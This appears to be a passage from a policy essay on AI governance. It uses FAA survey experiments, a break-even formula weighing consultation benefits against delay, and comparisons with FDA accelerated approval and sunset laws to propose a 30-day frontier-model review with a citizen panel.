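| Invited comments and sought out groups that might not respond | 4.88 |
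| Stakeholders, plus comments | 5.05 |

The stakeholders were airline executives, union leaders, safety advocates and passengers. Combining their discussions with public comment raised the score by 0.63 points, about half a standard deviation. Ordinary public comment raised it by only 0.15 points, and a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 7% of the time if comments had no effect. Trump and Harris voters gave similar answers.

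The wording may explain part of the gap. People who read about ordinary comment learned only that the FAA had invited comments. People who read about the combined procedures also learned that it had considered the comments carefully and answered the significant ones in writing. US agencies generally have to do both in ordinary notice-and-comment, so the experiment may underrate it. The gap may also show that people care more about whether an agency answers comments than whether it invites them.

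Mini-publics improved the overall score, but their effect on answers to the direct question about legitimacy was too small to distinguish from chance.

The second experiment added delay as a factor. Feinstein and Walters used conjoint analysis, a method market researchers use to find out which product features matter to buyers. Each of 1,800 people saw six pairs of procedures and picked one from each pair. A computer randomly varied four features of each procedure: who drafted the proposal, how the FAA took comments, whether there was a public advocate, and how many months the procedure added. Because the other features roughly even out, if people picked procedures with a four-month delay more often than those with a 25-month delay, the difference shows how much the extra months bothered them.

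| Added delay | How often people chose it |
|---|---|
| 4 months | 56.8% |
| 9 months | 55.9% |
| 12 months | 56.0% |
| 18 months | 55.0% |
| 25 months | 49.6% |
| 51 months | 40.7% |
| 102 months | 35.3% |

Delay made no statistically significant difference to people's choices until it reached 25 months. They chose procedures with a mini-public 48.0% of the time, compared with 40.3% when FAA staff wrote the draft alone, an advantage of 7.7 points. Increasing the delay from four months to 25 reduced how often they chose a procedure by 7.2 points, which almost cancels that advantage, so a mini-public was worth about 21 extra months to them.

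Stakeholder drafting had an advantage of 21.2 points over a quick decision without comments and remained preferable until the process took somewhere between 51 and 102 months. People preferred ordinary comment until it took about 51 months. When the FAA also sought out underrepresented groups, people still preferred the process even at 102 months.

This is good evidence against the claim that the public is indifferent to procedure, but it doesn't show that people would wait 21 months for a panel on an AI system. The shortest delay in the experiment was four months, far longer than the 30-day federal review of models. Participants saw how many months the FAA would deliberate, but the story didn't mention anyone suffering or losing anything in that time. People waiting for a vaccine might have answered very differently.

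The researchers also measured what people thought of the agency and which procedure they preferred. They did not test whether participation would lead to a better retirement age. Outside an experiment, few people know how the FAA makes its rules, so a better procedure might not affect its reputation. Feinstein and Walters reply that people do learn about procedures when a decision threatens them. That seems likely for tenants facing a new surveillance system, but less likely for millions of people who use a chatbot.

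### A break-even rule

A decision-maker can compare the benefits of a consultation with the harm of waiting for it. The consultation is worth holding if:

p × G + A > c × d

A consultation is worth the delay if p × G + A is at least c × d. Here p is the chance that the consultation changes the decision, G is the average gain from such a change, A is any gain from wider acceptance, c is the loss from each day of waiting, and d is the number of days the consultation adds. The longest worthwhile delay, in days, is therefore (p × G + A) ÷ c. The cost of running the consultation should also count, but it is usually small compared with the loss from delaying an important system.

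Rubber-stamping makes p zero, so the consultation can only help by making people accept a decision they couldn't have influenced. Stalling occurs when the right side is larger. G can be negative, because an unrepresentative or badly informed group may make the decision worse. A can also be negative. In the Belgian experiment on mini-publics, political support fell when the government didn't adopt their recommendations.

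Suppose a hospital network has a tool that would catch two cancers a day that doctors now miss. A consultation with patients and nurses has a 10% chance of exposing a fault, and fixing it would let the tool catch another 200 cancers over the 400 days the hospitals expect to use it. The expected gain is 20 more cancers caught, as many as the tool would catch in ten days, so the consultation is worth up to ten days of delay. A five-day consultation would clearly be worthwhile, but a two-month one would leave 120 cancers undetected for an expected gain of 20. If taking part also persuaded more patients to be screened, and this caught another ten cancers, the limit would rise to 15 days.

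Suppose a developer wants to publish the weights of a powerful model, and its users would gain $10 million a day. A consultation has a 1% chance of persuading the developer to hold the model back and avoid $20 billion in harm. The expected benefit of consulting is $200 million, which justifies a delay of up to 20 days.

All these numbers are invented. The table below shows how the limit changes in different circumstances, leaving out any gain in acceptance.

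| Invented case | Chance of a change | Gain from the change | Cost per day | Longest worthwhile delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical tool | 10% | 200 cancers | 2 cancers | 10 days |
| Same tool, but the hospitals would fix the fault after 40 days of use | 10% | 20 cancers | 2 cancers | 1 day |
| Same tool, but a rival product already catches most of these cancers | 10% | 200 cancers | 0.5 cancers | 40 days |
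| Model with published weights | 1% | $20 billion | $10 million | 20 days |
| Same model on the developer's servers, withdrawn after early harm | 1% | $400 million | $10 million | Under half a day |
| Published weights, with a 75% chance that a rival causes the same harm anyway | 1% | $5 billion | $10 million | 5 days |
| Same, but the rival's model also meets most users' needs | 1% | $5 billion | $2 million | 25 days |

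### Irreversible decisions

Whether a mistake can be corrected later makes a big difference in both examples. If the hospitals would find and fix the fault after 40 days, asking people beforehand prevents only the 20 missed cancers from that period, so it is better to start using the tool almost at once and consult patients while it runs. The same is true of a model on the developer's own servers, if the developer really would withdraw it. Published weights can't be recalled, so almost all the useful input has to come before the release.

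Delay can also cause irreversible harm, so waiting isn't always the safe choice. A patient whose cancer spreads during a public consultation can't get the lost time back, and people die every day that a vaccine is withheld in a pandemic. Most people lose very little, though, by waiting another week for a better chatbot, and a developer that holds back a model can usually release it later.

Even when the stakes are high, the public may not be the right group to ask. If the danger is that a model could help someone design a pathogen, 40 randomly chosen people are unlikely to discover it, and the extra days might be better spent on expert testing. So p should reflect only the changes that public input would prompt and expert work wouldn't. A panel could still influence how much risk the developer accepts in return for the benefits, since that isn't a technical question.

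### Other suppliers

As the table shows, a competitor's release of a similar system can weaken the case for consultation or strengthen it, though companies often argue that it makes waiting pointless. One company's caution prevents less harm if the rival would cause the same harm anyway. But users lose little while they wait if the rival also provides most of the benefits. In the invented example, the limit falls from 20 days to five when the rival poses the same danger without the benefits, and rises to 25 when it also provides most of the benefits.

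If customers move to a competitor during the delay, the company loses revenue, but the public may lose almost nothing. The daily cost of delay should include those lost sales only to the extent that switching leaves people worse off, for example because the competitor's system is less safe. A waiting period for every developer would prevent much of this switching and would delay the danger longer than a pause by one company could.

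### Where the numbers would come from

People who want to deploy a system usually have a good idea of what is lost with each day of delay, but nobody knows in advance what a consultation will reveal, so its benefits are easy to underestimate. Past consultations give a rough first estimate of p. In Golden's small sample, comments changed the core policy of about one rule in ten. An agency could gradually replace such guesses with its own figures by recording what each consultation changed and what happened afterwards.

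Adding up gains and losses also hides how they are distributed. A benefits system that saves a million people five minutes each and wrongly cuts off 100 families could look worthwhile in total. Those families might reasonably object that no amount of saved time entitles an agency to skip asking them. The agency could guarantee the people at most risk a short hearing whatever the calculation shows, and use the rule to decide whether a longer consultation is justified.

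## How could public input fit into a 30-day model review?

Suppose a civilian agency has 30 days to examine each new frontier model and can approve it, limit its use or refuse it. The actual US federal review also allows 30 days, but it is voluntary and the White House keeps its terms secret.

Thirty days is too short to recruit a panel, teach it about AI and agree on what would make a release acceptable. The reviewer would do that work before any model arrives and use the 30 days to consider what is new about the model.

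| When | What happens | People | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months before | A standing panel and open comment settle the conditions for release | 60 panel members for 8 days | €268,000 a year |
| Days 1–3 | The developer submits the model, and the reviewer publishes a summary and a default decision | 6 panel members check the summary | Staff time |
| Days 3–12 | Anyone can comment | No limit | Staff time |
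| Days 4–14 | Staff meet affected groups | 4 groups of 15, for up to 2 days each | €52,000 |
| Days 19–21 | The panel meets from Friday to Sunday | 30 panel members | €67,000 |
| Day 26 | The reviewer publishes its decision and answers the public in writing | | Staff time |
| Days 27–30 | People can point out factual errors | No limit | Staff time |
| Within 6 months | The panel reconvenes, and approval ends unless the reviewer renews it | 30 panel members for 3 days | €67,000 |

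These cost estimates use the OECD averages of about €67,000 for a citizens' jury and €13,000 for a council of 15. Training 60 people for eight days is roughly equivalent to four juries. Public input on four models a year would cost about €1 million in total, a little over half the average cost of one full citizens' assembly. The true cost would be higher, since those averages are several years old and don't include secure rooms or the reviewer's own staff.

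The panel works at the same time as the technical testers, so it adds hardly any delay. Under the break-even rule, it therefore needs to provide only a small benefit.

The US Department of the Interior already uses a similar timetable. In 2025 it adopted emergency procedures that shortened reviews of energy and mining projects from months or years to a few weeks. A law firm's summary on Mondaq describes how the department could finish a full environmental impact statement in 28 days, with about ten days for written comments and a public meeting. But people comment while officials are still writing the statement, so they can't respond to its findings. According to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Environmental Justice Tracker*, the department can choose whether to hold a comment period, its 14-day assessments have none, and it didn't seek comment on the procedures themselves.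 The timetable shows that a comment period can fit into four weeks, but not that the comments would influence decisions.

Meta's Oversight Board, an outside body that rules on the company's content decisions, does not take public comments in urgent cases. It decides these cases in 48 hours to 30 days, which it considers too short for comments, according to Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board will take on more cases and make decisions faster*. Skipping comments makes sense in a 48-hour case but is harder to justify in one that takes a month.

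### Conditions settled in advance

The 60 panel members, drawn by lottery, spend four days learning about AI, just as Toronto's planning panel spent four days learning about planning. They then spend another four days deciding what they would require. The wording of their question matters a great deal. In the Lockdown Debate, the Ada Lovelace Institute asked participants "under what circumstances" a contact-tracing app would be appropriate, so people could name conditions instead of voting yes or no. The reviewer publishes the panel's draft for 60 days of open comment, then issues a final version with every change marked.

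The conditions might include these:

- The developer can withdraw the model within 24 hours.
- If the model greatly helps unskilled people carry out cyberattacks, organizations that defend important networks get it at least 14 days before anyone else.
- The developer has started monitoring for harm by the day of release.
- The developer publishes weights only if the model would be acceptable with all its safeguards removed, because users can remove them.

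Before applying, companies would know what they had to show, as vaccine makers did after the FDA's October 2020 guidance. The panel could change a great deal at this stage, including how much risk the reviewer accepts in return for a model's benefits.

Conditions as vague as "adequate safeguards" are a formality, while conditions that demand something impossible, such as proof that nobody will misuse the model, block every release. A reader could check for both problems by applying the conditions to the last ten models released. The conditions are probably too weak if all ten would have passed without any change, and they in effect ban new models if none could have passed.

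### During the 30 days

The developer submits its own test results with the model. By day 3 the reviewer checks those results against the standing conditions and publishes a default decision, which is the decision it would make if it learned nothing more. This gives people something specific to criticize and lets anyone later compare the default with the final decision. The reviewer's own testers may also change the decision, so the reviewer has to mark which changes came from them and which from the public.

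Staff seek out affected people rather than waiting for them to find the summary. If the model is unusually good at imitating voices, for example, staff might meet bank customers who have lost money to fraud, call center workers, older people living alone and hospital receptionists. Unions, clinics and legal aid offices can help find them quickly. These meetings could reveal a harm that testers hadn't considered, such as a receptionist releasing medical records to someone who sounds like a patient's daughter.

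The reviewer could turn this step into a formality by inviting only friendly groups, so it should publish a list of the groups it invited and those that declined, along with participant-approved notes of each meeting. A group that declines can still comment in writing, but it can't delay the review.

Thirty of the panel's 60 trained members then meet for three full days, so the meeting can go ahead even if half the panel is busy or ill. They receive the default decision, the notes from the meetings, a selection of the comments and the test results so far. They can recommend release, a smaller release, extra safeguards, a delay or no release. They have more than twice as long as participants had in the Ada Lovelace Institute's Lockdown Debate, and they have already had their training.

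The panel could stall the review by repeatedly asking for more time, so it should be able to request only one extension, of up to 14 days, by a two-thirds vote. It should also have to state what it expects to learn, so that readers can later check whether the extension produced that information. If the panel has objected to five default decisions and the reviewer has changed none of them, the process is probably a rubber stamp.

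On day 26, the reviewer responds to the panel's recommendations and the main comments and gives reasons. ECNL, a European nonprofit that works on civic freedoms, recommends publishing which input officials accepted and rejected, then allowing a second period for review. The remaining four days are enough to point out that the reviewer misread a test or ignored an argument, but not to reopen the debate. Someone also has to be responsible for the response. The federal review involves various officials instead of a single office, according to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework*, so the public wouldn't know who should reply.

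If 30 days were too short, the reviewer could also use the period when only selected partners have the model. This period typically comes before public release, according to the law firm Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*. OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 for 13 days, which would have been long enough for a trained panel to meet.

### Secret test results

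US criminal courts already let ordinary people hear classified evidence. Defense lawyers generally need a security clearance to see it, but jurors don't, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Classified Information Procedures Act (CIPA)* (2024). The judge first decides which secrets the trial needs and can replace a document with a summary, so jurors may see only a small part of the original. A substitute must leave the defendant with "substantially the same ability to make his defense", and courts expect it to be worded neutrally.

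A similar standard would suit the summary of a model's tests. Its readers should be able to argue for or against release almost as well as people who have read the full results. The summary could report, for instance, that the model broke into 12 of 20 test networks unaided, without explaining how it did so. Publishing it would also alert competitors to the model a few weeks before launch, but if the rule covers every developer, each would get the same notice of the others' models.

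The public can't tell whether a summary of the results is fair without seeing what it leaves out. Six panel members with security clearances could read the full results on days 1 to 3 and tell everyone else whether the summary is fair, but they wouldn't get extra votes.

Waiting for security clearances could delay public input. In the US trade advisory system, outsiders with clearances see confidential negotiating texts. GAO's *International Trade* (2009) found that slow clearances had delayed appointments until agencies began granting interim ones so that new advisers could start work. A standing panel could avoid most of this delay by applying for clearances when it recruits its members. The same review describes advisers who were the only non-business member of their committee and felt isolated, which is a reason to clear six people instead of one.

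Clearances can also stop people from speaking publicly. In 2014 the US trade office proposed a committee to represent the public interest, but The Intercept (2015) reported that civil society groups widely refused to join because they wouldn't be able to talk about what they saw. The six panel members should therefore have a written right to announce that a summary is misleading, even if they can't say why.

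A judge or other independent official could settle such a dispute in time. When the government appeals a ruling on classified evidence during a US trial, the higher court must hear the case within four days and decide within another four. At that speed, a dispute that began on day 3 would be over by day 11, eight days before the panel meets.

Officials would still have an incentive to hide too much. In criminal cases, courts often dismiss the charges if the government refuses to disclose evidence the defendant needs. Similarly, the reviewer could approve only a narrower release when the panel can't see enough to judge a wider one.

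### Lobbying

Drawing the panel by lottery prevents companies from choosing its members. The U.S. trade advisory system has no such protection. The American Economic Liberties Project's *Business Interests Dominate U.S. Trade Advisory System* (2023) found that 401 of 479 advisers (84%) represented business. A newspaper had found almost the same share nine years earlier. The group campaigns for less corporate influence, but the imbalance is large enough that defining "business" differently would probably not remove it.

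Companies would still lobby the reviewer, especially while it was writing the conditions, because one favorable sentence in them would help with every later model. The reviewer should publish a log of its contacts with outsiders at both stages, so that readers could see whether the developer had ten private meetings with officials while patients' groups had one. During the 30 days, developers should speak to the panel only in recorded sessions, with equal time for critics.

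Even with a log, the developer will always know the most about its own model, so the panel needs technical advisers whom the developer neither chooses nor pays.

### People in other countries

A national reviewer answers to its own citizens, but a model released in one country may reach most of the world the same day. The federal framework doesn't seem to have settled even what other governments can see. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asks whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments, and Axios reported that it was unclear whether any of those governments could become trusted partners.

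The reviewer can most easily hear from people abroad while it is setting the conditions, because it then has months to translate the draft and hold meetings. During the 30 days, it could hold one of its four group meetings online with people in another country. It could choose a country where many people use the developer's models or where the new capability is likely to cause harm. For example, a fraud tool that works in Tagalog should prompt a meeting with people in the Philippines, even if American testers see nothing unusual.

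A fifteen-person panel can't represent the rest of the world, and the reviewer would have no legal duty to protect people in other countries. Agreements between countries would do more for them. If Canada and Japan had similar panels, each country's reviewer could promise to respond to recommendations from the other countries' panels as well as its own. A foreign panel would get the public summary but not the classified results, and it shouldn't be able to pause the 30-day review period.

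### If the reviewer can't refuse

The federal review has no formal power over developers, though Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, suggests that the government might use it to impose "soft mandates". A public panel could still work with this review, but only if the developer promised in advance to respond to the panel's advice. Meta made a stronger promise when it agreed to be bound by the Oversight Board's rulings in urgent cases.

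If the developer had made no binding promise to follow the reviewer's recommendation, the reviewer would publish it on day 26, and the developer would have to accept it or explain its refusal before launch. A developer could still ignore embarrassing advice, but that would be harder if government buyers or insurers asked to see its response.

If officials privately persuade a company to delay or restrict a model, outsiders may wrongly credit the panel's advice. Publishing the panel's recommendation, the developer's answer and any separate government request would let them tell whether the panel influenced the decision. The panel's organizer should also tell members at the start that the reviewer can't refuse a release.

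### After the release

*Stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system's entire lifecycle* describes how even highly participatory projects often stop involving people at launch. The author's team wants community councils in Malawi to oversee updates to a voice system for reporting crises, but this work is at an early stage.

In the example, approval is provisional and ends after six months unless the reviewer renews it. A review starts sooner if:

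- the model plays a substantial part in a death or a serious cyberattack;
- anyone shows that it has a dangerous capability the tests missed;
- the developer makes a major change to it; or
- the developer is more than 14 days late with a monitoring report.

Ten panel members can also demand an early review, so the decision doesn't depend entirely on the officials who approved the model.

There is little evidence on expiry dates for AI approvals, but other fields have long experience with similar arrangements.

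| Arrangement | Total | Confirmed or continued | Ended | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA accelerated approvals for cancer drugs, 1992–2022 | 167 | 102 | 31 | 34 |
| EU conditional approvals of medicines, 2006–2016 | 30 | 11 | 2 | 17 |
| Reviews of Texas agencies and programs since 1977 | 603 | 507 | 42 abolished, 54 merged or transferred | |

The closest comparison is the FDA's accelerated approval of cancer drugs. The FDA allows a drug onto the market because of an early sign such as shrinking tumors, and the company must then confirm that it helps patients. Tibau, Cliff and colleagues (2025), in *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval*, followed 167 approved uses until August 2024. By then, companies or the FDA had withdrawn 19% of them, so provisional approvals can be reversed in practice.

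But it took a median of 3.8 years to withdraw an approval, during which patients kept taking drugs that might not help them. The median was 7.3 years when the confirming trial hadn't begun by the time the FDA approved the drug. Drugs whose trials start late may differ in other ways, and this comparison covers only the 31 that were withdrawn. Still, it supports requiring an AI developer to begin monitoring a model by launch day. Nine of the 31 drugs were withdrawn because nobody had produced the confirming data.

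A company can also meet the requirements for confirmation without showing that its drug helps patients live longer. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* examined 90 approvals from 2012 to 2020, many of them also in the larger study. Companies had met the FDA's requirements for 57% of them, but only 30% had evidence that patients lived longer. An AI developer could likewise pass its six-month review by reporting how many users were satisfied, even though the panel had wanted to know how many were defrauded.

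European regulators ended fewer approvals. The European Medicines Agency's *Conditional marketing authorisation* reports that regulators didn't revoke or suspend any in the first ten years, and that companies withdrew two for commercial reasons. These approvals come up for renewal every year, so the regulators had many chances to end them. They may have chosen good drugs, or renewal may have become routine. In 2019, they did revoke approval for a cancer drug after a larger trial found that it didn't help patients live longer.

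In Texas, an agency closes on a set date unless the legislature votes to continue it. The Texas Sunset Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* shows that 7% of reviews led to abolition and another 9% to a merger or transfer. Changes were much more common, as legislators have adopted 80% of the commission's recommendations since 2001. The commission is describing its own success, and abolishing an agency is much harder than ending a permit, but the record suggests that scheduled reviews usually lead to changes and only occasionally to closure.

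Bar-Siman-Tov (2017), in *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation*, found that most of the Israeli temporary laws he studied had expired, contrary to the usual belief that legislators always renew them. Some had probably served their purpose, so expiry doesn't prove that anyone had reconsidered them. He also found that legislators' use of these laws didn't fit the theory that temporary laws help governments experiment and learn.

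An expiry date can make careless approval more likely. The Westminster Foundation for Democracy (2022) notes that expiry dates help governments pass controversial laws in a crisis by reassuring critics that the laws won't be permanent. A developer could win over a doubtful panel in the same way, and argue six months later that the model can't be withdrawn because too many people depend on it.

Renewal should therefore require a fresh decision, and approval should end if nobody makes one. The Archbridge Institute reaches the same conclusion about US state laws, warning that expiry dates become symbolic when renewal is automatic. Its evidence is less convincing because it associates these laws with 27% higher output per person within ten years, an implausibly large effect that shrinks considerably in stricter comparisons.

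Ending an approval can also do harm. Hospitals and businesses that use the model need time to replace it, so the reviewer should allow perhaps 60 days unless the danger is immediate. The reviewer could also restrict only the model's riskiest uses. People can judge whether the reviews matter by how many led to a new restriction, how long each took and whether the reviewer ever let an approval lapse.

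Developers may replace a model before its six months are up. Any unresolved problems should then carry over to the new model. Otherwise, a company could avoid every review by releasing new versions. None of these measures work for models with published weights.

### A capability nobody foresaw

The most serious objection to this design is that conditions set in advance may not fit the model that arrives. A panel might spend months on hacking and biological weapons, and the next model might instead be dangerous because it can keep up thousands of convincing long-term friendships at once. The developer could truthfully say that it had met every condition the public set. The old conditions would then make the release look more legitimate than it was, and officials could use them to dismiss new objections. In 2023, California's robotaxi regulator similarly rejected San Francisco's complaints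 by pointing to rules from 2020.

The best reply is to include a condition for surprises. If the testers or a third of the panel members present think a model can do something important that the conditions don't cover, the default changes from full release to a small, closely monitored one. The panel then spends its three days on that capability, and the reviewer can't answer an objection by saying the matter was already settled. All the conditions expire after a year, so the panel has to reconsider them even if no one complains.

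This protects people only when somebody notices the capability within 30 days. Users may discover it months later, when only the early review can help. The reply is therefore fairly good for models a developer can withdraw, but poor for published weights.

Developers would also be less sure of the outcome, since a model that met every written condition might still get only a limited release. Allowing only one 14-day extension limits the delay, but the reviewer would have to define "important" carefully to stop people from calling every improvement a surprise.

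### When there are only hours

Sometimes a decision can't wait for public consultation. If criminals are using a model to shut down hospitals, the reviewer may have to cut off access that night. The panel can still influence the decision by settling beforehand who may give such an order, what evidence they need and how long the order lasts. The European Ombudsman similarly recommended that the European Commission define which situations are urgent enough to justify skipping its usual steps.

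The order could lapse after 14 days unless the reviewer renews it. Before then, a panel could meet to hear from people who had lost access about how the loss was harming them. The US government's June 2026 action against two Anthropic models was followed by 18 days of private talks, which would have been long enough for such a meeting. If the order turns out to have been a mistake, the panel can recommend changes to the emergency conditions.

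| Time available | Example | Before the decision | While deciding | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours | Cutting off a model during an attack | Conditions say who may act, on what evidence and for how long | No public input | Published reasons, a panel meeting, and an order that lapses after 14 days unless renewed |
| About 30 days | Releasing a frontier model | Standing panel and open comment set the conditions | Summary, ten days of comment, meetings with affected groups, three-day panel, written answer | Expiry after six months, or an earlier review if something goes wrong |
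| Months | Writing safety rules, or approving a city's first robotaxis | Broad questions before officials draft anything | 60 days of comment on a draft, with a citizens' jury or assembly | Scheduled review, using complaints and monitoring data |
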